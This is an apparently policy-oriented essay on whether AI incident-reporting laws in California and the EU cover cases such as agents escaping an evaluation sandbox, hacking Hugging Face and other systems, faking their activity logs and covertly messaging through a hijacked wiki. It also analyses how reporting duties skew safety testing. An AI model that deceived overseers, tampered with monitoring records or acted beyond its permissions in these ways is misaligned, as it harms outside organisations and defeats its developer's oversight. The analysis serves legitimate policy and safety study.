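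**Deceptive techniques.** In July, Arnold and Llerena thought it was uncertain whether the models had been deceptive. The models might simply have used every available means to solve the task, and the public did not yet know whether they had tried to hide what they did. Investigators later found that agents had faked their logs. This makes deception much easier to establish, because it is hard to think of an innocent reason for an agent to falsify a record of its own actions.

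**Against the developer, to subvert its controls or monitoring.** This part also looks satisfied. The sandbox was one of OpenAI's controls, and OpenAI could have monitored the agents partly through the activity logs. However, OpenAI could argue that the agents were trying to get the test answers and bypassed its controls only for that purpose.

The behaviour must also occur **outside an evaluation designed to elicit it**. This exception covers only behaviour that the test was meant to bring out, such as deception in a test of deception. The break-in began during an evaluation, but OpenAI designed that evaluation to measure hacking on set tasks inside a sandbox, and Arnold and Llerena saw no sign that it had planned for an attack on a real company. This requirement is therefore probably met too. However, a company that described its evaluations broadly enough, for example as tests of "any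 unexpected conduct", could try to bring almost anything within the exception.

**Materially increased catastrophic risk.** This part is the most doubtful. The case for applying it is that the models did two things that SB 53 associates with catastrophe: they evaded their developer's control and carried out a cyberattack without human supervision. They also rebuilt their means of communication after OpenAI removed it. The case against is that stealing test answers from an AI platform is far less serious than the catastrophes SB 53 describes. Arnold and Llerena add that almost any improvement in a model's abilities increases the potential consequences of its actions, so greater hacking ability alone can't be enough.

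SB 53 does not say what to compare the risk with. Suppose a developer estimates the yearly chance of a catastrophe from its model at 1 in 10,000, then raises the estimate to 1 in 2,000 after an incident. The increase sounds material when stated as fivefold, but may not when stated as 0.04 percentage points. A developer that had never made an estimate would find it even easier to conclude that the incident had not demonstrated an increase.

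Jonathan Snow of Cal OES told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. The agency told the site that SB 53 isn't meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident. Snow spoke before METR and Redwood published their findings about the faked logs. Those findings strengthen the argument that deception occurred but don't show whether the risk of catastrophe materially increased, so Cal OES could reasonably reach the same conclusion again.

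The result is still unsatisfactory because the state needed details of the incident to decide whether the developer had to report it. Arnold and Llerena object that incident reporting is supposed to provide that kind of information. The law also lets the developer make the first decision about whether an incident must be reported. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

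### Why OpenAI reported to the AI Office

OpenAI did notify the AI Office, although lawyers disagree about whether it had to. Applying the EU definition to the break-in gives a doubtful answer on each of the four outcomes:

- **Death or harm to health:** no one has reported any.
- **Critical infrastructure:** Hugging Face is important to AI developers, but it is not a power grid or a hospital, and the disruption does not appear to have been irreversible.
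- **Fundamental rights:** exposing personal data could breach data protection law. Fischer and Presta write that most of the reported attacks by rogue agents did not expose any.
- **Property or the environment:** Hugging Face had to deal with the intrusion, but Arnold and Llerena describe the monetary harm as limited.

The break-in fits the Commission's extension to serious cybersecurity breaches much better. OpenAI has signed the Code, which gives signatories five days to report such a breach. It had already told the public about the break-in, so notifying the regulator revealed little more. Failing to report it would have risked a fine once the Commission's powers took effect in August. These reasons would have been enough for OpenAI to report the break-in, though it may have had others.

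One of the models was unreleased, so the AI Act's exemption for testing before release may apply. Küsters, of the think tank Centre for European Policy, concludes that the incident probably falls outside the reporting duty because the affected model was unreleased and the evaluation was internal.

GPT-5.6 Sol was a released product available in Europe, so DIGITAL SME, an association of small European technology companies, argues that its provider had a duty to report serious incidents. That argument depends on the model having been on sale in Europe at the time of the attack. OpenAI has also said that the unreleased model was chiefly responsible, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

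The exemption also does not cover testing in real-world conditions. OpenAI meant to test its models in a sandbox, but they acted on a real company's systems. It is unclear whether an accidental escape counts as real-world testing. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told MLex (2026) that the Act cannot create a "regulatory black hole" once an experimental agent leaves its controlled environment.

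The Commission told MLex that internal use, including this kind of testing, might count as placing a model on the market. It plans to decide case by case. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this did not provide enough legal certainty.

Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, conclude that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. If unreleased models alone carried out a similar attack, at least the argument based on GPT-5.6 Sol would not apply. If the exemption then applied, a company would have to report an attack that happened the day after it released the model, but not one that happened the day before. This gap would matter because companies run their most demanding hacking tests before release, often with safeguards off. The state laws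 avoid this problem because their incident-reporting duties cover both released and unreleased frontier models.

### The German wiki, RubyGems and the Australian portal

Several other incidents were hard to classify under these definitions. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI agents took over a dormant German-language wiki and used it to pass messages to one another, leaving about 18,000 posts over two months. Outside researchers discovered the activity. No one has shown that the agents stole anything or caused measurable harm, so The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* judged that the episode did not fit neatly into the Code's categories for security breaches or serious harm.

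News accounts conflict on whether OpenAI reported the wiki incident. The Next Web, citing Reuters, wrote that Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier had confirmed receiving a report but would not say when it arrived. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, published on 18 September, says OpenAI had not reported it.

Euractiv focused mainly on RubyGems, an online software registry. Independent security researchers said OpenAI agents had targeted it in May and tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the researchers' claim. A Commission spokesman said the AI Office was in contact with OpenAI but had received no formal incident report. Euractiv inferred that OpenAI may be interpreting the reporting duty narrowly, reporting its most serious known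 incident but not the smaller ones.

An OpenAI agent breached an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI waited a month after discovering the breach before emailing a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and said it should have shared its early findings instead of waiting to finish its investigation. The Code's deadline for reporting serious breaches is five days, but no American law clearly required OpenAI to report this one.

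Google, like OpenAI, was slow to disclose an incident. Its Gemini model hacked three companies during a test run by an outside laboratory, and Google took nearly two months to tell the public, which it did when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. The case also shows that a developer may depend on an outside laboratory's logs to learn what its model has done.

### Proposals to report observable events

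Arnold and Llerena want reporting to depend on whether the government or the public would learn something about risk from an event. They suggest including events that are unexpected, indicate advanced abilities in areas such as biology and hacking, or reveal failures of safety and security. They think deception or loss of control should be enough to require a report, but that a report should not depend on proving either. They would also make companies report the theft of a model even if it had caused no harm.

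Some of these criteria still call for judgement, since a company could say that it had expected almost anything. Arnold and Llerena would therefore give an agency a narrow power to refine the definition by rule. The agency could turn the criteria into a list of events that a company can observe, such as:

- a model gains internet access that its developer did not authorise
- a model enters or takes over an outside organisation's system without permission
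- a model alters or deletes the records that its developer uses to monitor it
- someone copies a model's weights without authorisation

The Hugging Face break-in would meet the first three conditions, and the German wiki and Australian portal incidents would meet the second. Whether the RubyGems incident qualifies would still depend on the disputed facts. But the dispute would be about what the agents did, which logs could help settle, and no longer about whether their actions increased the risk of catastrophe.

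Such a trigger would probably change what companies record. Under SB 53, a developer can comply without tracking unauthorised internet access, as long as nothing catastrophic follows. If the access itself were reportable, the developer would need to detect, count and investigate each case.

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September, recommends extending the mandatory reporting rules to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. It also recommends that regulators specify which data companies must preserve and require more reliable ways of tracing an agent's actions to its developer. These changes would cover a model that escaped its sandbox and did nothing else, an event that companies would want to learn from before a worse one happened.

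### Investigations after a report

The four facts in a Californian report would not have explained the Hugging Face break-in. Arnold and Llerena list questions that were still open when they wrote, some of them from the AI researcher Stephen Casper: how hard the sandbox was to escape, whether OpenAI's instructions put strong pressure on the models to succeed, how the safeguards on these models differed from those on public models, and whether OpenAI had seen similar behaviour before.

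Some of the questions have numerical answers that a regulator could compare across incidents, such as how long the company took to detect the breach and how long it then took to stop the agents. If one company typically detected unauthorised access in an hour and another in two months, the regulator would learn a good deal about how well each could control its models. Unlike a count of incidents, detection time would also improve with better monitoring.

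So far, companies have answered such questions voluntarily. The METR and Redwood investigation was useful, but OpenAI limited it to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although the company had noticed irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or how the company handled the incident. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI told Mission Local that the report was good but contained almost nothing about OpenAI's failures as an organisation.

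Arnold and Llerena would give authorities investigative powers, since officials often cannot know which details they need until after an event. GovAI recommends independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, followed by a plan to fix the problem and checks that the company has carried it out. Küsters compares this with aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as commercial ones. Under that model, investigators could have asked what OpenAI knew in May.

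### OpenAI's own request

In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, saying the law should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). OpenAI had opposed SB 1047, an earlier bill that Governor Newsom vetoed. Senator Scott Wiener told Mission Local he believed SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face incident.

OpenAI has a clear commercial interest in this position. A company that voluntarily discloses its incidents attracts criticism that its competitors avoid by staying quiet, as Arnold and Llerena also note. A legal duty to disclose would put them all in the same position. This commercial interest doesn't make OpenAI's request insincere, and it gives other companies that disclose incidents a good reason to support a broader rule.

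None of the current laws clearly requires reports on misalignment that does no damage. OpenAI's voluntary policy, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published on 16 September, sets out how the company will track, investigate and disclose misalignment. It came with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. However, OpenAI can change the policy at any time, and it decides which cases to include.

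### The costs of wider reporting

A broader definition could produce a very large number of reports. Suppose a company's agents complete 10 million tasks a week and exceed their permissions in one of every 100,000, or 100 times a week. If each event takes 20 hours to investigate and write up, the company needs 50 full-time employees to do it. The regulator would receive 5,200 reports a year from this company alone, and most would probably describe minor violations, such as an agent opening a folder it didn't have permission to open.

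The company could instead send a monthly count of these events, with the number of tasks and a few examples, and fully investigate only the most serious 1%, which would leave one investigation a week. Arnold and Llerena recommend periodic, aggregated reporting for similar reasons, with rapid reports only for the small group of incidents that need an immediate response. They would also limit the paperwork for the wider group of events.

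Singer, Ziosi and colleagues list how to triage the reports among California's important early choices. The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, warns in *California's AI law works by staying narrow* that SB 53's reporting could become a formality if Cal OES does not analyse and share what it receives. The risk is greater under a broader law, because a regulator that received thousands of trivial reports could easily overlook an important one, much as OpenAI overlooked the warnings in its models' reasoning.

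Requiring a detailed report within 72 hours could also take engineers away from stopping the incident, because the people who understand it best are the ones who have to stop it. Arnold and Llerena suggest a simple notice first and a full report after the company has contained the problem. The Code already works roughly this way, with a first report, updates and a final report. The four facts California requires would be adequate as a first notice if the law also required a second report.

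The most serious drawback is that a company may look less hard for incidents if it has to report everything it finds. SB 53's reporting deadline runs from when the developer discovers an incident, so a developer that never discovers one has nothing to report. Broader definitions would strengthen the incentive not to look, because more discoveries would lead to paperwork, bad publicity and possibly an investigation. California's Attorney General is already investigating the Hugging Face hack.

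GovAI proposes trying out safe harbours, which would protect companies from some legal consequences if they reported incidents early and candidly. Safe harbours could also protect careless companies, so they should not excuse a company from fixing the problem or compensating victims. They would work best alongside a minimum standard for monitoring. Without that standard, a company could still avoid scrutiny by keeping poor logs, and most of the useful information would come from companies that already monitored their models closely.

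*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, a 2025 study, notes that existing proposals have different and sometimes conflicting goals. A system for helping engineers learn from failures works better if reports are confidential and carry no punishment, while one for holding companies to account needs names, publicity and penalties. The two systems could be separate, with near misses going into confidential, aggregated reports and break-ins that affect outsiders going into named reports that could lead to an investigation.

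If an incident report describes a weakness that other attackers could use, there is good reason to keep it from the public for a while. But organisations with the same weakness need to know about it, and other developers need to know whether their agents might behave in the same way. GovAI therefore recommends that regulators make sure the lessons reach the whole industry, which the EU's rules do not routinely require.

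## Why reporting duties can favour some measurements over others

A company that must report every incident it finds has a reason to look less hard. Reporting duties can also skew its planned evaluations. A safety team that spends more time on one risk usually has less for another, so if a duty makes good evidence on one risk more valuable to the company, the team may neglect another risk that matters just as much.

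In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, the economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) worked out when rewarding measured work draws effort away from other work. One of their examples was a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to drill the basic skills in the tests and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication.

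### A model with two tasks

In the model, a principal pays an agent to do two tasks but can measure performance on only one. To apply it to the reporting laws, treat the regulator and the public as the principal and the AI company as the agent. The measured task is testing for misuse, and the unmeasured one is testing for loss of control. (Companies can measure some aspects of loss of control, but outsiders find the results much harder to interpret.)

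The model uses these symbols:

- *t*₁ and *t*₂ are the agent's effort on misuse tests and on loss-of-control tests.
- *x* = *t*₁ + *ε* is the result the principal sees, where *ε* is random error with variance *σ*².
- *αx* + *β* is the agent's pay. The reward for each unit of measured performance is *α*, and *β* is a fixed sum.
- *C*(*t*₁, *t*₂) is what the effort costs the agent, and *B*(*t*₁, *t*₂) is what the principal gains from it.
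- *r* is how much the agent dislikes risk.

The agent chooses its effort to maximise

*αt*₁ + *β* − *C*(*t*₁, *t*₂) − ½*rα*²*σ*²

The last term is the cost of having pay depend partly on luck. The agent puts more effort into each task until the next unit costs as much as it earns. Each unit of effort earns *α* on misuse tests and nothing on loss-of-control tests. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people enjoy working up to a point, so the agent may still do some loss-of-control testing.

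Whether a higher reward for misuse tests draws effort away from loss of control depends on *C*₁₂, the amount by which an extra unit of one kind of effort raises the cost of an extra unit of the other. When *α* rises by a small amount, *t*₂ changes by

−*C*₁₂ / (*C*₁₁*C*₂₂ − *C*₁₂²)

times that amount. *C*₁₁ and *C*₂₂ measure how quickly each task gets harder as the agent does more of it, and the bottom of the fraction is positive. If *C*₁₂ is positive, the tasks compete and the reward draws effort away from loss of control. If it is zero, the reward has no effect on the other task. If it is negative, work on one task makes the other easier, and the reward increases both.

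Holmstrom and Milgrom also derive the best reward for the principal to set:

*α* = (*B*₁ − *B*₂*C*₁₂/*C*₂₂) / (1 + *rσ*²(*C*₁₁ − *C*₁₂²/*C*₂₂))

*B*₁ and *B*₂ are the values to the principal of one more unit of misuse testing and one more unit of loss-of-control testing. Suppose the measurement is perfect, so *σ*² is zero, and *B*₁ is 4 and *B*₂ is 6. If the tasks don't affect each other, the best reward is 4. If each extra unit of misuse testing displaces half a unit of loss-of-control testing, the best reward falls to 4 − ½ × 6 = 1. If *B*₂ were 8 instead, it would fall to 4 − ½ × 8 = 0.

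If the agent finds the two kinds of effort interchangeable, any positive reward for the measured task moves all the effort to it. If the unmeasured task is essential, the principal does best to pay a fixed wage and ignore the measurement, even if the agent doesn't mind risk.

### An illustrative budget of 100 hours

Suppose a company's evaluation team has 100 hours to divide between the two risks. If the company cared only about the reward for misuse results, it would spend all 100 hours on misuse, however small the reward.

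Real companies have other reasons to study loss of control, and the first few hours on a risk usually teach them more than later ones. Suppose the company gets value *w*₁√*t*₁ from *t*₁ hours of misuse testing and *w*₂√*t*₂ from *t*₂ hours of loss-of-control testing. Each weight *w* combines the company's own interest in the risk with whatever it gains from reporting on that risk. The best split is then *t*₁/*t*₂ = (*w*₁/*w*₂)². The weights in the table are invented.

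| Situation | Weight on misuse | Weight on loss of control | Hours on misuse | Hours on loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reporting duty | 1 | 1 | 50 | 50 |
| Reporting rewards only misuse evidence | 2 | 1 | 80 | 20 |
| Reporting also gives some credit for loss-of-control evidence | 2 | 1.5 | 64 | 36 |
| Reporting rewards both equally | 2 | 2 | 50 | 50 |

A reporting duty might also persuade the company to pay for more testing. If the budget in the second row grew to 150 hours, the team would spend 120 on misuse and 30 on loss of control. The company could truthfully announce that it had increased safety testing by half, although it had cut its work on loss of control from 50 hours to 30. At the same split, it would need a budget of 250 hours to bring that work back to 50.

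The frontier laws don't pay companies for good scores, so the reward has to take other forms, such as fewer questions from a regulator, less legal risk and better publicity. Outsiders can't easily tell how much these matter when a company sets its budget. The example shows which way a lopsided reward pushes companies, but the real effect could be much smaller.

### Evidence from nursing homes

There is good evidence that American nursing homes behaved this way when the Nursing Home Quality Initiative made them disclose scores on selected aspects of their care. Lu (2012), in *Multitasking, Information Disclosure, and Product Quality*, found that scores improved on the aspects that homes had to report and got worse on the others. Lu found no evidence that homes had cut the resources they put into quality, so they had probably moved effort from the unreported aspects to the reported ones.

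Customers also became more responsive to the published scores, which gave homes a strong reason to improve them. AI companies probably face less of this pressure, since few people choose a chatbot by reading its Model Report. But the government chose which aspects of care nursing homes had to report on. A frontier developer has much more say over its own tests, so it can also favour the ones it expects to do well on.

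### Cheap misuse tests and empty sections

Even without a reward for high scores, misuse tests are easier to defend than loss-of-control tests. Biological tests have established benchmarks and a natural human comparison, while a company testing for loss of control may have to invent the scenario, justify the threshold and explain why the model didn't simply recognise the test. Under the Code, the company must also be able to justify its choice of method if the AI Office asks. An hour of misuse testing therefore tends to leave a company with fewer questions to answer, while an hour of loss-of-control testing may leave it with more.

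A company can't quietly leave out a risk that the law names. The Code requires every signatory to assess loss of control, so an AI Office official who finds 40 pages on biology and half a page on loss of control can ask why. The Code's text on the Future of Life Institute's site also requires companies to estimate, for each risk with tiers, when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. A company that has never measured how well its models evade oversight would struggle to make that estimate, and the gap would be easy to see.

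When a law names a risk that companies must report on, an official can spot an empty section much more easily than a weak one. If ten hours of simple tests make the section look complete, the company gains little from doing more. Naming the risk therefore guarantees some work on it, but getting good work requires a reader who knows the subject and has the power to ask for more. The AI Office has that knowledge and power, while Cal OES mostly lacks them.

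### Penalties for misleading statements

SB 53's ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk could also affect what companies choose to measure and discuss. A company can easily prove that its model answered 62% of the questions on a virology benchmark correctly, but it would have much more trouble proving that the model is unlikely to resist correction. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model represents this difference with the risk term ½*rα*²*σ*², where *σ*² is the variance of the measurement error. Tripling the typical error makes this term nine times as large. A cautious company can avoid the risk by saying nothing about properties that are hard to measure.

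A commenter on the LessWrong post *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* argued that the rule gives companies a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk. Another commenter, tlevin, replied that the penalty does more good than harm as long as the law also requires companies to disclose enough detail, which SB 53 probably does. The first commenter answered that companies would still have an incentive to stay silent in interviews and blog posts, where nothing requires them to speak.

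A developer must include in its transparency report any assessment it carried out under its framework, but it can stop its researchers from blogging about a worrying experiment. Researchers are still working out how to test for loss of control, so such informal accounts matter more for that risk than for misuse.

The legislature reduced the danger by amending the bill before passing it. According to a California Assembly analysis, the amendments added the exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith and cut the maximum penalty, which had been $10 million. The exemption favours a company that reports what it observed. A company that saw no tampering in 1,000 tasks could easily defend reporting that result and adding that the rate could still be 0.3%, but it would have a harder time defending the claim that its agents do not tamper with monitoring. A lawyer might still advise silence,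 since the company would be relying on the exemption after an investigation had begun, but under this rule honest researchers have little to fear from stating their uncertainty.

### The option not to assess

A company can avoid a bad result by not running the test. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, the codified text of California's SB 53, requires a large developer to send the state a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. A developer that made no such assessment could argue that it had nothing to summarise, unless it had promised one in its framework.

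Arnold and Llerena warn that if a duty to report depends on a risk assessment and the law sets no minimum standard for that assessment, companies have an incentive to skip it or do it less rigorously. SB 53 sets few such standards. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* notes, for example, that the act doesn't specify how developers should test their guardrails.

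In another invented example, a test for tampering costs $200,000 and has a 20% chance of finding a problem. Finding the problem early saves the company $3 million, but if the company has to publish the finding, bad publicity and delays cost it $4 million.

| Rule | Company's expected gain from testing | Likely choice |
|---|---|---|
| No duty to report | 0.2 × $3 million − $0.2 million = $0.4 million | Test |
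| Publish the result of any test | 0.2 × ($3 million − $4 million) − $0.2 million = −$0.4 million | Don't test |
| Report in confidence, which costs $1 million instead of $4 million | 0.2 × ($3 million − $1 million) − $0.2 million = $0.2 million | Test |
| Publish the result, with a certain $1 million penalty for not testing | −$0.4 million, compared with −$1 million for not testing | Test |

The duty to publish leads the company to skip a test it would otherwise have run for its own benefit. Keeping the results confidential or making the test compulsory solves the problem. Arnold and Llerena recommend both minimum requirements and letting companies anonymise and aggregate their reports. Confidentiality means the public learns less. Compulsory testing depends on enforcement, and in this example the company would still skip the test if it thought it had less than a 40% chance of paying the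 penalty.

Minimum requirements can also recreate the problem they are meant to solve. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that factory workers paid by the piece may produce more at the expense of quality. If a law required 1,000 trials for loss of control, a company could run 1,000 easy ones that its model recognised as tests. The law would also need to require realistic scenarios, and a regulator would need some way to check that they were realistic.

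A duty to look for incidents is the equivalent of a minimum test. The Code's drafters explain that information about an incident may be scattered, overwritten or lost by the time a company learns of it, so companies need to start tracking beforehand. Signatories must also review sources such as police reports, news stories and research papers, and help users and other companies report incidents to them. SB 53 lets large developers choose how to identify critical safety incidents, so a minimum monitoring standard would make more difference there.

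A shared template would make missing assessments easier to notice. IAPS's *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* offers a single standard for internal-use reports that companies could follow under three regulatory frameworks. It covers a company's safeguards and the risks that remain. No law requires companies to adopt it, but an official could compare a thin summary with the template and ask about anything missing.

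### Release deadlines and periodic reports

The timing of a report can also favour misuse tests. Suppose a company plans to release a model on Friday. On Monday, a propensity evaluation records three apparent cases of tampering in 1,000 tasks, and staff need two weeks to find out whether the model tampered or the grading software made a mistake. The company can delay the release or go ahead with a vague sentence about the result. Next time, the team has a reason to choose tests that finish on schedule, such as a multiple-choice biology benchmark.

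Arnold and Llerena note that METR and other evaluation organisations have argued for periodic reporting partly for this reason. If a report were due every three months, a team could spend two weeks on a strange result without delaying a release. Periodic reporting would also save time if the company released models often, because one careful report could cover several of them.

Under the Code, a company may get an extension for its Model Report. This helps the people writing the report more than the people running the tests, because the company must still complete its full risk assessment before release.

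Periodic reports also cover models that a company hasn't released. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argues that an AI agent could sabotage research or copy itself out of the company during internal use or even training, and that testing just before release would be too late to catch this. A law that requires reports only on release also makes keeping a powerful model in-house slightly more attractive. Of the two regimes, SB 53 comes closer to periodic reporting, with its regular summaries of internal use.

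In its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR proposed to periodically assess the risk of loss of control at each company as a whole, instead of one model at a time, and combine the results into public assessments of the industry. Periodic company-wide assessments suit this risk better than release reports do, because the risk depends on a company's monitoring and security as well as on any one model.

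The main drawback is that the company may train a much more capable model between reports. Suppose the length of task that models can complete doubles every four months. It would grow about 1.7 times in three months and 2.8 times in six. A quarterly report on today's model would be reassuring about the next one only if the company's safeguards could handle a model that completed tasks 1.7 times as long. If progress sped up to a doubling every two months, a quarterly report would need a margin of about 2.8 times, the same as a six-monthly report needs now.

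Companies might also behave well only when a report is due. *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality*, a working paper on nursing-home inspections, found that homes improved several core aspects of care for an inspection and dropped nearly all of the improvements as soon as it was over. The inspection ratings still predicted which homes were better than others. AI companies' quarterly reports should use records from the whole quarter, so that a company can't improve its figures much by monitoring its agents closely only in the last week.

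Periodic reports shouldn't entirely replace checks at release, because a company could release a dangerous model the day after filing a report. A sensible compromise would be for companies to run a short check before release to see whether the new model undermines the conclusions of the last full report, and to leave slower investigations for the periodic reports.

### Tests that serve both purposes

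The two-task model is least useful when one piece of work helps with both risks. For example, AISI's hacking test of Claude Mythos 5 addressed a misuse question but also showed how often Mythos 5 went beyond the limits of its task. The runs were already paid for, so staff needed only to read the transcripts with a second question in mind. Techniques that stop an AI model from deliberately underperforming also improve both kinds of test. In the two-task model, *C*₁₂ is negative for such work, so rewarding misuse testing would increase what the company learns about loss of control.

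The share of a company's tests that measure both capability and misconduct depends partly on the regulator. If the AI Office asked for evidence of misconduct from every hacking test, companies would have a reason to design those tests to measure both. A multiple-choice biology test can't be used this way because it gives the model little chance to misbehave.

Many safety researchers also care about loss of control whether or not anyone rewards them for studying it. Their concern keeps some of that work going, much as the weight of 1 in the example kept 20 hours for loss of control when reporting rewarded only misuse evidence. But it may not prevent effort from shifting to what is reported. Lu found in *How Do Nonprofits Respond to Quality Disclosure?* that non-profit nursing homes responded to disclosure rules as strongly as for-profit ones did, improving what they had to disclose while other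 aspects of care got worse. Non-profit status is only a rough sign of how much staff care, but the result is a reason not to rely on good intentions. The researchers who worry most about loss of control may also not be the people who set an AI company's budget.

Holmstrom and Milgrom find that a principal should put the tasks that are easiest to measure into one job and the rest into another, with stronger incentives for the first. An AI company could follow this advice by giving loss of control its own team, whose hours managers couldn't move to misuse tests before a deadline. If 40 of the 100 hours were reserved for that team, misuse would get 60 hours and loss of control 40, even if reporting rewarded only misuse evidence.

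The Code requires management to oversee whether the people responsible for systemic risk have enough staff, money and computing power. Under the Code, a company can also help show that it has divided responsibilities properly by having the risks monitored by an executive who doesn't run research or products. But the Code doesn't reserve any resources for a particular risk. The second draft came closer to doing so, with a target of 10% of research hours for exploratory safety research, though a company could have met that target without spending any of those hours on loss of control.

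## What companies measure and publish in practice

If reporting duties push companies towards misuse tests, the effect should be visible in their safety frameworks and system cards. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have all revised or added to their frameworks since 2025, so readers can compare versions from before and after the new duties took effect. All five companies' frameworks now cover loss of control. They usually describe its thresholds in words, whereas several of their misuse thresholds are test scores.

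### Safety frameworks in 2025

Safety frameworks began as voluntary documents. METR introduced the idea in 2023, and METR later counted twelve companies that had published one.

Researchers at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates companies' risk management, graded twelve of these frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025). They scored each company on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that combined the best practices of all twelve would have scored 54%.

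| Area | Median score | Score from combining the best practices |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Safeguards and other risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |

The last row covers thresholds and limits on acceptable risk, which matter most for the choice of metric. No company had good thresholds for others to copy, although a company could have greatly improved its governance by copying its competitors. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, often because they used words such as "severe" without a measurable condition. Most scored near zero on commitments to look for unknown risks. For loss of control, companies typically described open research directions instead of safeguards.

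Stelling and colleagues graded companies on their written commitments. They checked whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, so a company that tested carefully but promised little would have scored badly. Aviation's standards are also demanding for a field as young as AI.

SB 53 makes a large developer's written promises enforceable, but Stelling and colleagues found that most companies hedged theirs, using phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important actions, including pausing development.

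In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute compared eight companies' frameworks with the Code's measures in three tables, *Indicator Risk Identification*, *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* and *Indicator Risk Governance*. It listed frameworks for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, but none for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud. The five frameworks, dated April to September 2025, are an imperfect baseline because xAI and Google DeepMind published theirs after the AI Act's duties for new models began on 2 August.

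The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that the same five companies published fuller frameworks as the American and European deadlines approached. The institute still thought the frameworks had "weak teeth" because they sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or clear authority to make decisions.

### Separate frameworks for compliance

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025, less than two weeks before SB 53 took effect. Anthropic was the first major AI company to detail its plans for complying, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). The framework covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, AI sabotage, and loss of control of AI, and it sorts models into tiers by capability. Anthropic wrote that much of the framework had evolved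 from practices it had followed for years under its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary policy from 2023 that remains in place.

OpenAI also split its commitments between two documents. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* is both its official framework under SB 53 and the public summary of the framework it keeps under the Code. Its older *Preparedness Framework* remains in effect and can go further than the law requires.

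The split could matter for enforcement. In the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promises to put safeguards in place during development if a model reaches a "Critical" capability threshold, whether or not it plans to release the model. The main rule in the *Frontier Governance Framework* is that OpenAI will not deploy a model whose remaining risk is above an acceptable level. SB 53 requires a developer to follow the framework it publishes under the Act, so the promise about development would probably be harder for California to enforce than the one about deployment. The ban on misleading statements might still apply if OpenAI misrepresented how it follows either document.

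Google DeepMind has kept a single framework. A GovAI researcher tentatively welcomed this in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a post that calls the separate compliance frameworks unnecessary. A single framework also means outsiders don't have to work out which promises the law covers. However, a company with only one framework may be reluctant to include ambitious promises, because they would become legally enforceable.

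### How the new frameworks treat loss of control

The table gives two rows to xAI, which rewrote its framework within six months.

| Framework | Threshold for loss of control | Test | Consequence | Law cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2026 | Three tiers based on autonomy, deception and unauthorised action | Unnamed evaluations, with score levels set in advance | No deployment unless the remaining risk is acceptable | SB 53 and the Code |
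| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Enough stealth and situational awareness that the company cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control | Unnamed "early warning evaluations" | Periodic risk assessments that include internal use, and more safeguards if needed | None given as a reason for the changes |
| Meta, version 2 | The model could substantially contribute to staff losing the ability to evaluate or monitor it | Assessments of listed abilities, such as disabling a monitor | Deployment only with validated safeguards; at the highest level, the same for development | General references to regulatory requirements |
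| xAI, December 2025 | Lying at least half the time on a benchmark called MASK | MASK | The model fails xAI's condition for deployment | SB 53 |
| xAI, June 2026 | Refers to risk tiers without listing them | Unnamed benchmarks, simulated deployments and monitoring | No release unless the risks are acceptable | The Code |

OpenAI's tiers are the most detailed. A first-tier model can reliably finish well-defined coding tasks and may underperform when told to. A second-tier model matches an expert on complex, sustained work and can reliably evade detection, including by people or software reading its chain of thought. A third-tier model outperforms the best experts, and monitoring can no longer reliably rule out that it is evading human control.

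OpenAI's tiers combine skill with stealth, so a model can fall between them. A model that worked like an expert but almost always got caught when it misbehaved would be too skilled for the first tier and not stealthy enough for the second. OpenAI decides by overall judgement, so it could place the model in either. The company calls all of these tiers "exploratory" except where they concern AI self-improvement.

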